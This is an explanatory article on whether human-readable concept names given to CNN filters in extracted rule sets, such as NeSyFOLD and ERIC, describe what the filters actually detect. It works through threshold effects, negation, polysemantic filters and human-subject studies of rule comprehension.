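# Faithfulness of concept names for learned rules and filters

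## Learned rules, filters and their names

Label faithfulness is the extent to which a word attached to part of a neural network describes exactly the inputs that part responds to. It is important for a family of image classifiers that convert a trained network into a short list of if-then rules. The conditions of these rules start as numbers, one for each internal unit of the network, which the builders then replace with words such as "bathtub" or "bed". The words let a person read the rules, but the rules work the same without them, so the words can be wrong without affecting the classifier's output.

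The networks are convolutional neural networks, long the standard tool for sorting images. Such a network takes in the pixels of a photograph and returns a class label such as "bathroom", and the weights in between give a person very little to inspect. One remedy is to keep the layers that process the image and put explicit rules in place of the layers that decide. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, cut the network after its last convolutional layer and let a learned rule set do the rest. One of their example rules is this:

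`target(X,'2') :- not 3(X), 54(X), not ab1(X).`

The sign `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". Image X belongs to class 2 if filter 3 is not active, filter 54 is active and an exception called ab1 does not apply. After naming, the same rule becomes:

`target(X,'bathroom') :- not bed(X), bathtub(X), not ab1(X).`

Anyone can follow the new version, but it seems to be about furniture, while the old one was plainly about two numbered parts of a machine.

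### From a filter to a condition

A filter is a unit of the network that scans an image for one learned pattern (Padalkar and colleagues call it a kernel). At each position it produces a number for how strongly the pattern is present, and the grid of these numbers is the filter's feature map. A rule's condition must be true or false, so NeSyFOLD reduces the grid to a single 1 or 0 in two steps. It first computes the norm of the feature map, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. It then compares the norm with a threshold. The filter counts as active (1) if the norm is above the threshold and inactive (0) otherwise. This is called binarisation, and the result determines whether the predicate `54(X)`, the condition in the rule, is true of image X.

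Reducing a feature map to its norm loses information about how its values are distributed. A map with a single 3 and three zeros has a norm of 3, and so does a map with 1.5 in all four places. The first might come from one clear bathtub and the second from a faint texture across the whole picture, but the rule receives the same 1 or 0 for both.

The threshold also depends on the filter. Padalkar and colleagues set it at 0.6 times the filter's average norm over the training images plus 0.7 times the standard deviation. For a filter with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the threshold is 8.8, which is below average. If the norms are spread evenly around the average, this filter would be active on more than half of all images. "Active" therefore means that the filter's response exceeded a threshold based on its own norms, which doesn't establish that it detected a particular object,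 such as a bathtub.

The ones and zeros go into a table with a row for each image and a column for each filter. An algorithm called FOLD-SE-M learns the rules from this table and the class labels, without any images or words.

FOLD-SE-M writes default rules, which hold unless an exception applies. The textbook example is `flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X)`. The "not" is negation as failure, so `not penguin(X)` holds whenever the program cannot establish that X is a penguin. For an image, the program's only facts are the active filters, so `not 3(X)` holds whenever filter 3 did not pass its threshold. If filter 3 is named "bed", this may be because the room has no bed, because the bed was photographed from an odd angle, or because the bed brought the filter to just under its threshold.

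The predicate `ab1` (for "abnormal") stands for an exception that has its own rule elsewhere in the rule set, perhaps `ab1(X) :- 17(X), not 8(X)`. To learn this rule, FOLD-SE-M takes the images that the main rule wrongly covers, swaps the roles of positive and negative examples, and runs again. The bathroom rule therefore shows only part of the condition for "bathroom". The signs are reversed inside the exception, so an active filter 17 counts against "bathroom".

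The order of the rules also matters. The interpreter checks them from the top, and the first one that applies decides the class. The fourth rule therefore has an unwritten condition that the first three did not apply.

### Renaming changes no prediction

Replacing "bathtub" with "giraffe" throughout the rule set would not change the class label of any image. Filter 54 would still produce the same feature maps and have the same threshold, and the truth of each predicate depends only on the binarised filter. Padalkar and colleagues describe running the interpreter on either the labelled or the unlabelled rule set. The only requirement is that different filters have different names, because the program would merge two filters that shared one. NeSyFOLD keeps the names distinct by adding numerals, as in "cabinets1" and "cabinets2".

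The usual measures of a rule set's quality, accuracy and fidelity, are calculated from its predictions. Accuracy is how often the rule set gives the correct class, and fidelity is how often it gives the same class as the original network. On photographs of bathrooms and bedrooms, NeSyFOLD reached an accuracy of 0.92 (the network itself had 0.97) and a fidelity of 0.93. Renaming a "bathtub" predicate "giraffe" would change neither figure. On ten kinds of scene, fidelity fell to 0.46, and better names would not have raised it. Neither measure is therefore evidence about whether the names are right. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) similarly reports that models that join a network to logical rules written in advance often predict well with predicates that encode distinct and unrelated concepts.

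Names start to matter when people act on them. Padalkar and colleagues want experts to check the rules for signs of bias, and they also propose writing rules for new classes using existing predicates, for instance that a scene with sand and water is a beach. In that second use, the names affect the predictions. If the filter called "sand" responds to any pale, smooth surface, the handwritten rule will classify snowy lakesides as beaches.

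The computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed renaming as a test in "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", his 1976 critique of his own field. He criticized programs with parts called UNDERSTAND or GOAL, calling such identifiers "wishful mnemonics". The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's explains these as names for what the programmer would like the program to do, rather than what it does. In a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), McDermott warns that a researcher who names his main loop UNDERSTAND may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott says the researcher should instead call it G0034 and see whether he can still persuade anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

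Eliezer Yudkowsky extends the test in *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences. He observes that the suggestive English names in an old-fashioned network of concepts "don't grow back" once deleted. The node HAPPINESS contained only its name, so without it nobody could work out from the rest of the program what the node had stood for.

Filter names are easier to check because filters respond to actual images. For filter 54, one can remove the name "bathtub", show a stranger the images that activate the filter most, and see whether the stranger chooses the same word. Rule systems of this kind even start with bare numbers, which McDermott wanted programmers to end up with. Any wishful naming happens afterwards, when somebody picks the word.

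Naming a learned unit or filter is riskier when more words could fit it. In *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025), the input is a three-by-three board of handwritten digits standing for X, O or blank. After training, the researchers checked whether each of the network's three output units responded consistently to one of the three symbols, and named it accordingly. With three units and three candidate meanings, a serious naming error is unlikely. A photograph of a bathroom contains dozens of nameable things, and a bathtub usually appears with tiles, taps and white enamel, so a filter named "bathtub" might be responding to any of these.

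It is a weak defence of loose naming to say that everyone involved knows the words are shorthand. Mitchell considers this defence for phrases such as "AlphaGo's goal" and answers that shorthand misleads the public and can shape how experts think about their own systems without their noticing. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make much the same complaint about language models, where researchers call the text a model produces before its answer a "reasoning trace" and so suggest that it shows how the model thinks. The defence is weaker still for rule sets. `bathtub(X)` is shorthand for "the norm of filter 54 passed its threshold", but the word was put there so that the reader would not have to look at filter 54.

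### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Fidelity is whether the rule set classifies images as the network does, and a computer can measure it without any names. For the bathroom rule, label faithfulness is whether filter 54 is active on images with bathtubs and inactive on the others. Checking this requires images in which someone has recorded where the bathtubs are. Plausibility is whether the rule looks sensible, and judging it takes only the everyday knowledge that bathrooms tend to have bathtubs and lack beds.

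A rule set can match the network and look sensible even when a filter's name is wrong. Suppose filter 54 is named "bathtub" but actually responds to glossy white surfaces. The rule set may still match the network on nearly every image, but a reader will be baffled when a white kitchen is classified as a bathroom, and will wrongly expect a copper bathtub to satisfy the condition.

Suppose that the bathroom photographs in the training set came from one estate agent, who stamped a logo in the corner, and that filter 54 responds to the logo. The rule "bathroom if logo" would look absurd, but it would be faithful, and readers could see from it that the network relies on the logo. One reason Padalkar and colleagues give for extracting rules is to find out whether a network relies on meaningful patterns or on coincidences in the data. Someone who named the filter "bathtub" because "logo" made no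 sense would hide the coincidence. Plausibility is therefore a poor guide to faithfulness, especially when the network has learned something it should not have.

### Precision, recall and the word "not"

Measuring how wrong a name is requires counting. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images contain a bathtub. The filter named "bathtub" is active on 250 of the 1,000, and 150 of those contain one.

| | Bathtub | No bathtub | Total |
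|---|---|---|---|
| Filter active | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Filter silent | 50 | 700 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The precision of the name is the share of activating images that contain the concept, 150 out of 250, or 0.60. Its recall is the share of images with the concept that activate the filter, 150 out of 200, or 0.75. (Intersection over union, a common score that punishes both kinds of error at once, would be 150 out of 300.)

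When `bathtub(X)` appears as a positive condition and holds for an image, the reader concludes that the image contains a bathtub. This conclusion is right 60 per cent of the time. The 50 bathtubs that the filter missed do not affect this figure, because the condition is false for those images.

A reader who sees `not bathtub(X)` concludes that the image contains no bathtub. The condition holds for the 750 images on which the filter does not fire, but 50 of them contain a bathtub, so the conclusion is wrong for 6.7 per cent. The 100 false alarms, which made the name unreliable in the positive condition, hardly matter here. The same name for the same filter is therefore poor in a positive condition and decent in a negated one.

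Saying "no bathtub" for every image would be wrong for 20 per cent of them, compared with 6.7 per cent of the images on which the filter is silent, so the filter's silence does carry information. But if the filter were renamed "giraffe", `not giraffe(X)`, read as "no giraffe", would be correct for all 750 silent images, because none of the 1,000 indoor photographs contains a giraffe. The error rate would be zero even though the name makes no sense. Wrong names are therefore easy to miss in negated conditions when the named concept is rare. A low error rate among silent images supports a name only if the concept is common enough that an unrelated filter's silence would be wrong fairly often.

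Both figures also depend on the mix of images. The same filter is active on 75 per cent of images with a bathtub and on 12.5 per cent of those without. In a collection where 800 of the 1,000 images have bathtubs, it is therefore active on 600 of the 800 and on 25 of the other 200. Its precision rises from 0.60 to 0.96, but 200 of the 375 images on which it is inactive contain a bathtub, so "no bathtub" is wrong for 53 per cent of them. Rule order often changes the mix. The fifth rule receives only the images that the first four did not take, and a precision measured on the whole test set may not hold for them.

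The bathroom rule applies only if its exception, `ab1`, fails. When a filter appears as a positive condition in `ab1`, either that filter must be inactive or another part of the exception must fail. Errors among the images where the filter is inactive therefore matter, even though its name has no "not" in front of it.

Checks of names have tended to focus on predicates that are true of an image rather than negated ones. To test whether filters matched their labels, Padalkar and colleagues took images that the rule set had classified correctly and inspected the predicates that were true of them. This method tests `bathtub(X)` but leaves `not bed(X)` untested.

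### Filters that respond to several things

So far the filter has detected one pattern, and the only difficulty has been naming it. There is some reason to hope for one pattern per filter, because Zhou and colleagues found in 2014 that networks trained to recognise scenes develop filters that act as object detectors. Padalkar and colleagues build on this finding but also accept that one filter may represent several concepts. When the concepts are unrelated, the filter is called polysemantic. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have no known feature in common. A common explanation is superposition, which Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe as the compression of many features into a limited number of dimensions.

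A filter can respond to several classes without being polysemantic, for example by detecting fur, which many dog breeds share. To distinguish such filters from polysemantic ones, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compute a profile for each class: the average contribution of each filter in the previous layer to the activation of the filter under study. If the filter detects a single shared concept, the profiles for different classes should be similar. In a ResNet-50 network, filter 1660 matters for both digital clocks and cauliflowers, but the two profiles have a cosine similarity of only 0.47 (identical profiles would score 1).

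That is barely under the researchers' cutoff of 0.5, so the similarity score alone is weak evidence. Their next experiment is more convincing. They split each polysemantic filter in the layer into two by deleting the connections that served mainly one of the two classes. On average, the first new filter had 114 per cent of the original activation on images of its own class and −9 per cent on images of the other, while the second had 125 and −21 per cent. The original filters seem to have combined two detectors with largely separate inputs. However, the method starts from class labels, so it would miss a filter that responds to both taps and towels but matters only for bathrooms.

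No single word fits a filter like 1660. Suppose it is active on all 130 images with clocks, all 120 with cauliflowers, and no others. The name "clock" then has perfect recall but a precision of 0.52, so `clock(X)` is wrong for nearly half the images it holds for. `not clock(X)` is never wrong, though it leaves out that there is no cauliflower either.

Joining several concepts with "or" can make a name more accurate but less informative. NeSyFOLD allows labels such as "cabinets1 door1", which readers have to know to read as "cabinets or door". "Clock or cauliflower" would be correct for all 250 images. But adding a word with "or" never lowers precision, so a name that listed every object in the data set would be true of every image and useless. A name with "or" also leaves the reader of a particular explanation unsure which object was in the image. *CoE* (2025) treats this ambiguity as an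 obstacle to understanding and picks the candidate description of a concept that best suits the context of the explanation. In a rule about kitchens, that might well be "cauliflower", even for an image in which the filter responded to the digital clock on the oven.

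## What readers gain from named predicates: experiments with people

People who build rule sets add words to help human readers, and experiments with people can measure how much the words help. The most direct experiments come from inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning in which a system uses examples to learn rules about relations, such as who is whose grandparent. These experiments involve no images or neural networks, but the learned rules have the same form as the bathroom rule, and some of their conditions also start without a meaningful name.

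### Invented predicates

A system of this kind starts with some known predicates, such as `father` and `mother`, and sometimes creates others while it learns. Suppose it has to define "grandparent". With only `father` and `mother` this takes four rules, because X may be the father's father of Y, the father's mother, and so on. The system can instead create a predicate `p1(X,Y)` that holds if X is Y's father or mother, and then write one rule:

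`p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y).`

Two more short rules define `p1`. The saving grows with longer chains. For great-grandparents, eight rules with 24 conditions become three rules with five conditions.

Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, call a predicate invented if the learned program defines it but the system's background knowledge does not. The background knowledge contains no name for `p1`, for example, though most people would call it "parent". The exception `ab1` in the bathroom rule is also invented in this sense, because FOLD-SE-M defines it during learning.

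The rule set uses the condition `54(X)` without defining it. A reader who doubts that `p1` means "parent" can read the two rules that define it, but filter 54 is defined in the network's weights, which a reader can't check in the same way.

### The family tree experiment

Schmid and colleagues tested whether people understand such programs better when the predicates have meaningful names. They measured comprehensibility by how accurately people apply a program to new cases after studying it. Their main experiment, in April 2016, had 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had all taken a course in Prolog, the language the rules were written in.

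Each student saw a family tree and four programs, which defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. The main predicate was always named `p`, so the students had to work out its meaning. For each program they answered seven questions, such as whether `p(bill,bob)` is true.

The researchers varied three things. Some students saw the conditions `father` and `mother`, while others saw `q1` and `q2`. Each student got two programs with the invented predicate `p1` and two without it. Some students had to propose a name for `p` before answering the questions, and others did so afterwards.

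Average scores were higher with meaningful names on all four programs, but the difference was statistically significant only for grandfather, at an estimated 1.55 more correct answers out of seven (p = 0.03). The estimate for great-grandparent was 1.12 (p = 0.069). For grandfather, the benefit of names also depended on whether the program contained `p1`, and the estimate for this dependence (−2.52, p = 0.017) was larger in magnitude than the benefit. On ancestor, students who saw the program with meaningless names and no invented predicate had the highest average.

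Schmid and colleagues conclude that meaningful names make programs easier to understand. Their data support a more modest claim, because the students given `q1` and `q2` also saw an abstract tree in which strings of letters replaced the people's names. Losing the familiar family setting may therefore explain part of the difference. The benefit also depends on expertise. In a pilot, 16 computer science students at Imperial College London who knew Prolog well did not benefit from meaningful names as a group, and 13 of them answered every question correctly.

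The evidence that invented predicates help is weaker still. They seemed to help with great-grandparent, the longest program, when the names were meaningless and the students had not yet been asked to think of a name. Even there, the gain of about 1.6 answers was not significant (p = 0.09).

### People who could name the predicate

Scores differed most between students who worked out the right name for `p` and those who didn't. The table gives their average scores out of seven, with the number of students in brackets.

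| Program | Correct name | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

The gap between correct and wrong names is significant for every program (p < 0.001). However, the table would look much the same even if having the right name didn't help people use a rule, because a student who understands the program can both name it and answer the questions. The order of the tasks is a better test because the researchers controlled it. Asking students to name `p` first brought no general improvement, which surprised Schmid and colleagues. Some of the Imperial students had named the predicates in their notes without being told to, apparently because it made the questions easier.

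The students' wrong names were often nearly right. They wrote "grandfather" or "grandson" for grandparent, and "related" for ancestor. As a name for "ancestor", "related" has perfect precision because every ancestor is a relative, but poor recall because siblings and cousins are relatives too. It would therefore mislead readers only in a negated condition.

Students who gave a wrong name still scored higher than those who gave none. This doesn't show that a wrong name is better than no name, since the groups that gave no name had only four to seven students, who may have understood the least or given up. The students could also see the definition of `p` while they answered, so they didn't need to rely on their own name for it, whereas readers of `bathtub(X)` have only the name.

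People can also use rules about a subject they do not recognise. In the late 1980s Donald Michie proposed an "ultra-strong" criterion for machine learning, which requires a system to communicate what it has learned in a way people can understand and use. The same research group tested this in December 2016 with 43 Osnabrück undergraduates. They disguised the grandparent program as a made-up chemistry problem. Of the 22 students who first tried to find the rule from examples, only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven before reading the rules learned by a system called Metagol, and 5.24 afterwards.

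Practice may explain part of this gain, because these students had already taken a similar test. But the remaining 21 students, who saw the rules straight away, averaged 4.33, also far above 1.76. Explicit rules can therefore help people even without familiar words such as "father". The experiment had no version with the family words, so we can't tell how much those words would have helped.

### Easier reading and a more accurate picture

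A high score in these experiments means the reader correctly worked out what the program implies. In the family tree, the condition names were guaranteed to be accurate because the researchers supplied the facts about who was whose father. With a rule set for images, a reader can reason perfectly from the names and still be wrong about what the classifier will do.

The "bathtub" filter in the earlier example missed 50 bathtubs and gave 100 false alarms in 1,000 images. A reader who treats `bathtub(X)` as true whenever a photograph shows a bathtub will disagree with the filter on those 150 images and be right about the condition 85 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only `54(X)` could do no better than guess "inactive" every time, which would be right for the 75 per cent of images on which the filter is inactive. The flawed name gives the reader a somewhat better picture of the classifier.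 But the rule is as easy to read as it would be if the name were perfect, so a reader cannot detect the 15 per cent error from how easily the rule reads.

### What the size of a rule set measures

Papers on extracting rules from networks often measure interpretability by the size of the rule set and cite *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) in support. That study and an earlier one, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), examined how people use decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. The researchers varied the number of lines, how often terms recurred and the number of "cognitive chunks", meaning new concepts the reader has to process.

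One decision set in the 2018 study describes an alien and defines it as "windy" if it is checking the news or coughing. The 2019 study compared named chunks with chunks whose conditions were repeated throughout the rules. A name shortens the rules but gives the reader another idea to process, so the number of lines alone doesn't fully measure even reading effort.

"Windy" is an absurd word for coughing or checking the news, but like `p1` in the family tree, it need not mislead anyone, because its definition is on the same page. These studies can therefore measure how much effort it takes to follow a definition, but they can't test whether a word correctly describes a filter, whose definition the reader never sees. The researchers in the 2018 study also wrote the explanations by hand, choosing ones that a machine could have produced, so there was no trained network that the names could misdescribe.

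There is good evidence that smaller models are easier to understand. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) reviews a 2011 experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, in which people answered less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence as models became more complex. A later study of decision trees by Piltaver and colleagues also found a clear relationship between complexity and interpretability. People who have to apply a rule set by hand will usually prefer a shorter one.

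Counting conditions gives each one equal weight. `father(X,Y)` and `bathtub(X)` each count as one, although the first is a recorded fact and the second depends on every convolutional layer up to filter 54. The count would also stay the same if every name were wrong.

Keeping rule sets small could even make naming harder. Suppose a rule for kitchens can use either the filter for both clocks and cauliflowers or a separate filter for each. The rule set with the single filter may be smaller, and by that measure more interpretable, but only the larger one could have an accurate one-word name for each condition.

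### Why some rules seem plausible

Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "interpretable". A model is comprehensible if people can apply it without mistakes, justifiable if it agrees with what they already know, and plausible if they are likely to accept it as an explanation. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is easy to apply, but few people would accept it.

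The wording and subject of a rule's conditions affect how plausible people find it, even when the rule predicts well. Fürnkranz and colleagues give examples of rules that an earlier system learned about the quality of life in cities. People gave high ratings to a rule that predicted high quality of life for cities that had hosted the Summer Olympics, and low ratings to one that predicted it for cities with at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000. Both rules separated the cities in the data well, but the Olympic rule offers a familiar reason why a city might be pleasant, while the other looks like a coincidence.

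In their experiments, Fürnkranz and colleagues collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. Participants saw pairs of learned rules about traffic accidents, quality of life, films or poisonous mushrooms, and in the first experiments they chose the more plausible rule in each pair. The researchers picked these topics because people could understand the rules but not reliably judge whether they were true, and they told participants that they did not need to check.

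There was no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and in two of the four subject areas they somewhat preferred longer ones. Two rules learned from the mushroom data suggest why. The first calls a mushroom poisonous if it has a foul smell, and it covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms. The second has five conditions, including a white veil and closely spaced gills, and it covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms. Neither rule covers any edible ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues find the longer kind intuitively more convincing because it describes the mushroom more fully.

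They relate such preferences to known cognitive biases, including the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. This bias could mislead readers of named filters. Suppose a rule has three positive conditions, and each condition's name is right 90 per cent of the time when the condition holds. If the errors are independent, all three names are right only 73 per cent of the time. Adding "tiles" and "taps" to "bathtub" may make a bathroom rule more convincing while making it less likely that every word is true of the image.

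Another bias they discuss is the recognition heuristic, a tendency to favour what one recognises. If it applies to filter names, readers may prefer "bathtub" to "glossy white surface" even when the second is more accurate. The experiments did not test this, because the conditions in their rules were recorded facts about cities, films and mushrooms, not names given to learned filters. They do show that asking people whether a rule seems convincing is a different test from asking whether they can use it.

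### Language models that name predicates

Naming invented predicates by hand takes time and often expert knowledge. In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on this task, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and several much smaller ones. They replaced the names in small logic programs with placeholders such as `h0` and prompted each model three times for better names. Each model then picked the best of its own suggestions. Four of the models scored all the proposals, giving 1 for a correct and precise name, 0.5 for a correct but overly general one, and 0 for a wrong one. For most of the programs, 14 people also scored the names on the same scale.

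On a program with 16 arithmetic predicates, GPT-4o and o3-mini each named 15 correctly. FalconMamba only copied the rules and named none correctly. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, and the kinds of mistake they made are more informative.

In the arithmetic program, where each predicate had its own definition, six of the seven models correctly named multiplication, and six named division. Gentili and colleagues also gave the models a single rule for the least common multiple, which multiplies two numbers and divides the result by their greatest common divisor. In that rule, multiplication and division appeared only as unnamed conditions, without definitions, and only two models named either correctly. Even without a definition, six models recognised "parent" as the unnamed condition in a rule for grandparents, where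 the context leaves little doubt.

The model judges made a related mistake. They gave "findLeastCommonMultipleIntermediate" the highest score for the unnamed multiplication, 0.625, ahead of "computeProduct" at 0.5. People gave these names 0.321 and 0.821. The first name describes what the predicate is for in this rule, whereas "computeProduct" describes what it computes and would still be right in another program. All four judges had also proposed names, so their scores were not an independent check.

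Filters in an image rule set are like the unnamed multiplication because they appear as conditions without definitions. A language model given only the rule for bathrooms could suggest "bathtub" for filter 54 because bathrooms have bathtubs. That name would make the rule plausible without using any evidence about the filter. To base the name on evidence, the model would need at least some images on which the filter was active and some on which it was not.

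People also made mistakes as judges, though fewer than the models did. For a predicate that meant "parent", they gave the name "parent" a perfect 1.0, but they gave "ancestor" an average of 0.429. Four of the 14 judges gave "ancestor" full marks and four gave it half. Gentili and colleagues count it as incorrect. Under their scoring rules, half marks seem defensible because every parent is an ancestor, but full marks do not. For a predicate meaning "is a divisor of", the model judges preferred the reverse relation, "isDivisibleBy", by 0.75 to 0.5, while the people preferred "isDivisor" by the same margin.

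Gentili and colleagues tried the method on a real chemistry data set with 24 unnamed predicates. They could not tell whether many of the suggested names were meaningful and concluded that an expert would have to decide. Most readers of such a program would be even less able to notice a bad name.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments tested whether readers given correct names understood a model better than readers given wrong names for the same model. Schmid and colleagues compared meaningful names with meaningless ones, and participants in Gentili and colleagues' study rated wrong names but didn't have to use them. A wrong name could be worse than a number, because someone who reads `54(X)` at least knows that they don't know what it detects.

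A direct test could show the same image rule set to three groups, one with numbers for the predicates, one with names checked against the filters, and one with those names swapped around. Each group would predict the class label of new photographs. The researchers would have to score the predictions against the classifier's actual output. If they scored them against the rules as written, as in the family tree experiment, a reader who correctly applied a wrong name would get full marks.

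## ERIC: filters named by hand

The simplest way to name a filter is to look at the images that activate it most and choose a word for what they have in common. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) did this in *ERIC* for networks that classify photographs of roads. They published example rules, the filter names and some of the classifier's mistakes, so readers can trace a name from the ten images that suggested it to the rule it appears in.

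### From a network to 25 rules

Townsend and colleagues took five kinds of scene from Places365, a large collection of photographs: desert road, driveway, forest road, highway and street. They trained a separate network for each of the ten possible sets of three, using a standard design called VGG16.

ERIC (Extracting Relations Inferred from Convolutions) sums the absolute values in each feature map. A filter is active on an image if this sum exceeds the filter's average over the training images. Unlike NeSyFOLD, ERIC does not adjust this threshold for spread. A decision tree then learns to predict the network's output from which filters are active, checking one filter at a time. Each path from the tree's root to a final answer becomes a rule.

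The rules worked best when they used the last convolutional layer, which has 512 filters. For desert road, forest road and street, ERIC produced 25 rules that used 33 filters and had 127 conditions in total. The rules were 90.3 per cent accurate on test images, compared with 94.7 per cent for the network. This was the best result of the ten. For driveway, forest road and street, the rules were only 69.6 per cent accurate, compared with 90.9 per cent for the network.

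ERIC can also extract rules from several layers, defining a filter in one layer in terms of filters in the layer before. A reader could then look up the definition of a condition, as with `p1` in the family tree programs, but would find more unnamed filters. The program also grew exponentially as the researchers added layers. They put only rules from the last layer into words.

### Ten pictures and a word

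Townsend and colleagues named the filters themselves. For each one, they looked at the ten training images with the highest totals and chose a word. They published pictures for 11 filters.

Some of the names look easy to choose. The images that activated filter 334 most strongly showed crowds in streets, those for filter 184 mostly showed cars, and those for filter 229 showed cliffs or mountains in deserts. The forest filters were harder to tell apart, but filter 118 seemed to respond to tree tops and filter 28 to tree trunks.

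Townsend and colleagues had more trouble with filter 88, which they named "grey" because some of its ten images had large grey areas. That is a weak reason, since many photographs of roads contain a lot of grey. The images for filter 269 had even less in common. Most came from forests, often with something in the middle, but this was a car in two images, a lake in another and planks of wood in another. They named this filter "TreesMisc" as a stopgap.

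Zhou and colleagues, whom the ERIC paper cites for support, used a stricter version of the same procedure in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014). Paid workers looked at the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly, wrote down the common theme and marked any images that did not fit. Each name's score was the share of images that fitted. ERIC's names have no such score, so "crowd" and "grey" look equally well supported once they appear in a rule.

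### Putting the rules into words

ERIC's rules refer to filters by letters. The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and the arrow leads to the class label. Here are four of the 25 rules:

| Rule | With letters | With names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | LW ∧ ¬SG → street | Crowd, no Grass → street |
| 13 | ¬AC ∧ CK ∧ ¬DO ∧ NI ∧ ¬SG → forest | no TreeTrunk, Grey, no TreeTops, NI, no Grass → forest |
| 17 | ¬AC ∧ ¬DO ∧ ¬JJ ∧ SG → desert | no TreeTrunk, no TreeTops, no TreesMisc, Grass → desert |
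| 25 | AC ∧ ¬DO ∧ ID ∧ SG → desert | TreeTrunk, no TreeTops, ID, Grass → desert |

Townsend and colleagues translated rules 1 and 17 themselves, and most of the names in the other two rules follow from those translations. "Grey" is an inference. The letters appear to number the filters from 0 the way a spreadsheet labels its columns, so AC would be filter 28 and CK filter 88. NI and ID remain as letters because neither translation includes them.

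Rule 1 classifies a place with people and no grass as a street. Townsend and colleagues accept that nobody would normally reason like this, because people also gather in other places and some streets have grass. But they argue that the network only has to tell streets from desert roads and forest roads, where crowds are rare. They defend rule 17 in the same way. A place with grass but no trees could be a field, but field is not one of the three classes, so it must be a desert road.

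They then used the rules to explain images that the network and the rule set had both misclassified in the same way. One image shows a forest road with people on it and no grass, and rule 1 classifies it as a street. The names work well here, because someone who took them literally would have predicted the mistake.

Rule 17 classified another image of a forest road as a desert. The image shows grass beside the road but also trees, so "no trees" is false of it even though every condition in the rule holds. Townsend and colleagues suggest that there may be too few trees to activate the filters. That is plausible, but the filters could also be detecting something narrower than trees, such as dense rows of trunks, and one photograph isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The phrase "no trees" also relies on a filter named TreesMisc, and the images that activated that filter most strongly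 had little in common beyond an object in the middle.

The paper uses rule 10 to explain why the third image, a street, was classified as a forest. Rule 10 requires two active filters and three inactive ones in the text, but three active and two inactive in the table. Rule 7 has a worse mismatch, because its class label is "forest" in the text and "street" in the table. Neither rule is usable as evidence about the names until someone checks it against the original program.

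The two untranslated rules are stranger. Rule 13 identifies a forest partly by the absence of tree trunks and tree tops, and rule 25 requires tree trunks for a desert.

The threshold may explain rule 13. Suppose there are equal numbers of desert, forest and street images, and the tree trunk filter's total averages 10 on forests and 1 on both deserts and streets. Its threshold is then 4. A forest photograph with a total of 3.5 counts as having no tree trunks, although the filter responded to it far more strongly than to a typical street.

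The filter in rule 25 may respond to a few lone trees in the desert, or to telegraph poles and other upright things. We can't tell which from the ten images used to name it, because they show only what activates the filter most.

### Grass or grassy desert

Townsend and colleagues named filter 500 (SG) "Grass" based on pictures of deserts with patches of grass. The single word is more convenient than the full description, but it makes a much broader claim about the filter because it also covers lawns, football pitches and the verges of forest roads.

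If the name is too broad, it will do little harm in a positive condition but can mislead in a negated one, as "related" would for "ancestor" in the family tree experiment. Rule 1 has a negated condition. If a picture shows a crowded street beside a grassy park, a reader who takes rule 1 to mean "people and no grass" will conclude that the rule does not apply. But if the filter responds only to grassy deserts, the rule does apply, and it classifies the picture as a street.

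The longer name would also change what rule 17 seems to show. With the short name, the rule reads "There is grass but there are no trees, so this is a desert", which looks odd without the researchers' explanation about the limited choice of classes. No explanation is needed if it reads "This looks like a desert with patches of grass and there are no trees, so it is a desert". On this reading, most of the desert detection happens in the layers below the rule.

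The picture of a forest road that was classified as a desert is some evidence for the shorter name, because filter 500 was active on it and it shows grass but not a desert. However, ERIC's total doesn't show which part of an image activated the filter, so it could have been something else, such as a sandy verge. Photographs of lawns would be a better test.

### What the strongest images leave out

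Suppose the tree trunk filter has a threshold of 4 and is active on 3,000 training images, and the ten strongest have totals above 30. The person naming the filter sees only those ten, a third of one per cent of the images for which the condition holds. They see none with totals between 3 and 5, where a small difference can make the condition true or false. Those images could show shrubs, fences or shadows, and the filter would still get the same name.

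Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a filter's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They switched off the filters of a ResNet-50 network one at a time and recorded how this changed the network's performance on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 15 images that activated a filter most accounted for only 0.26 per cent of its total effect, the top tenth for 31 per cent and the top half for 77 per cent.

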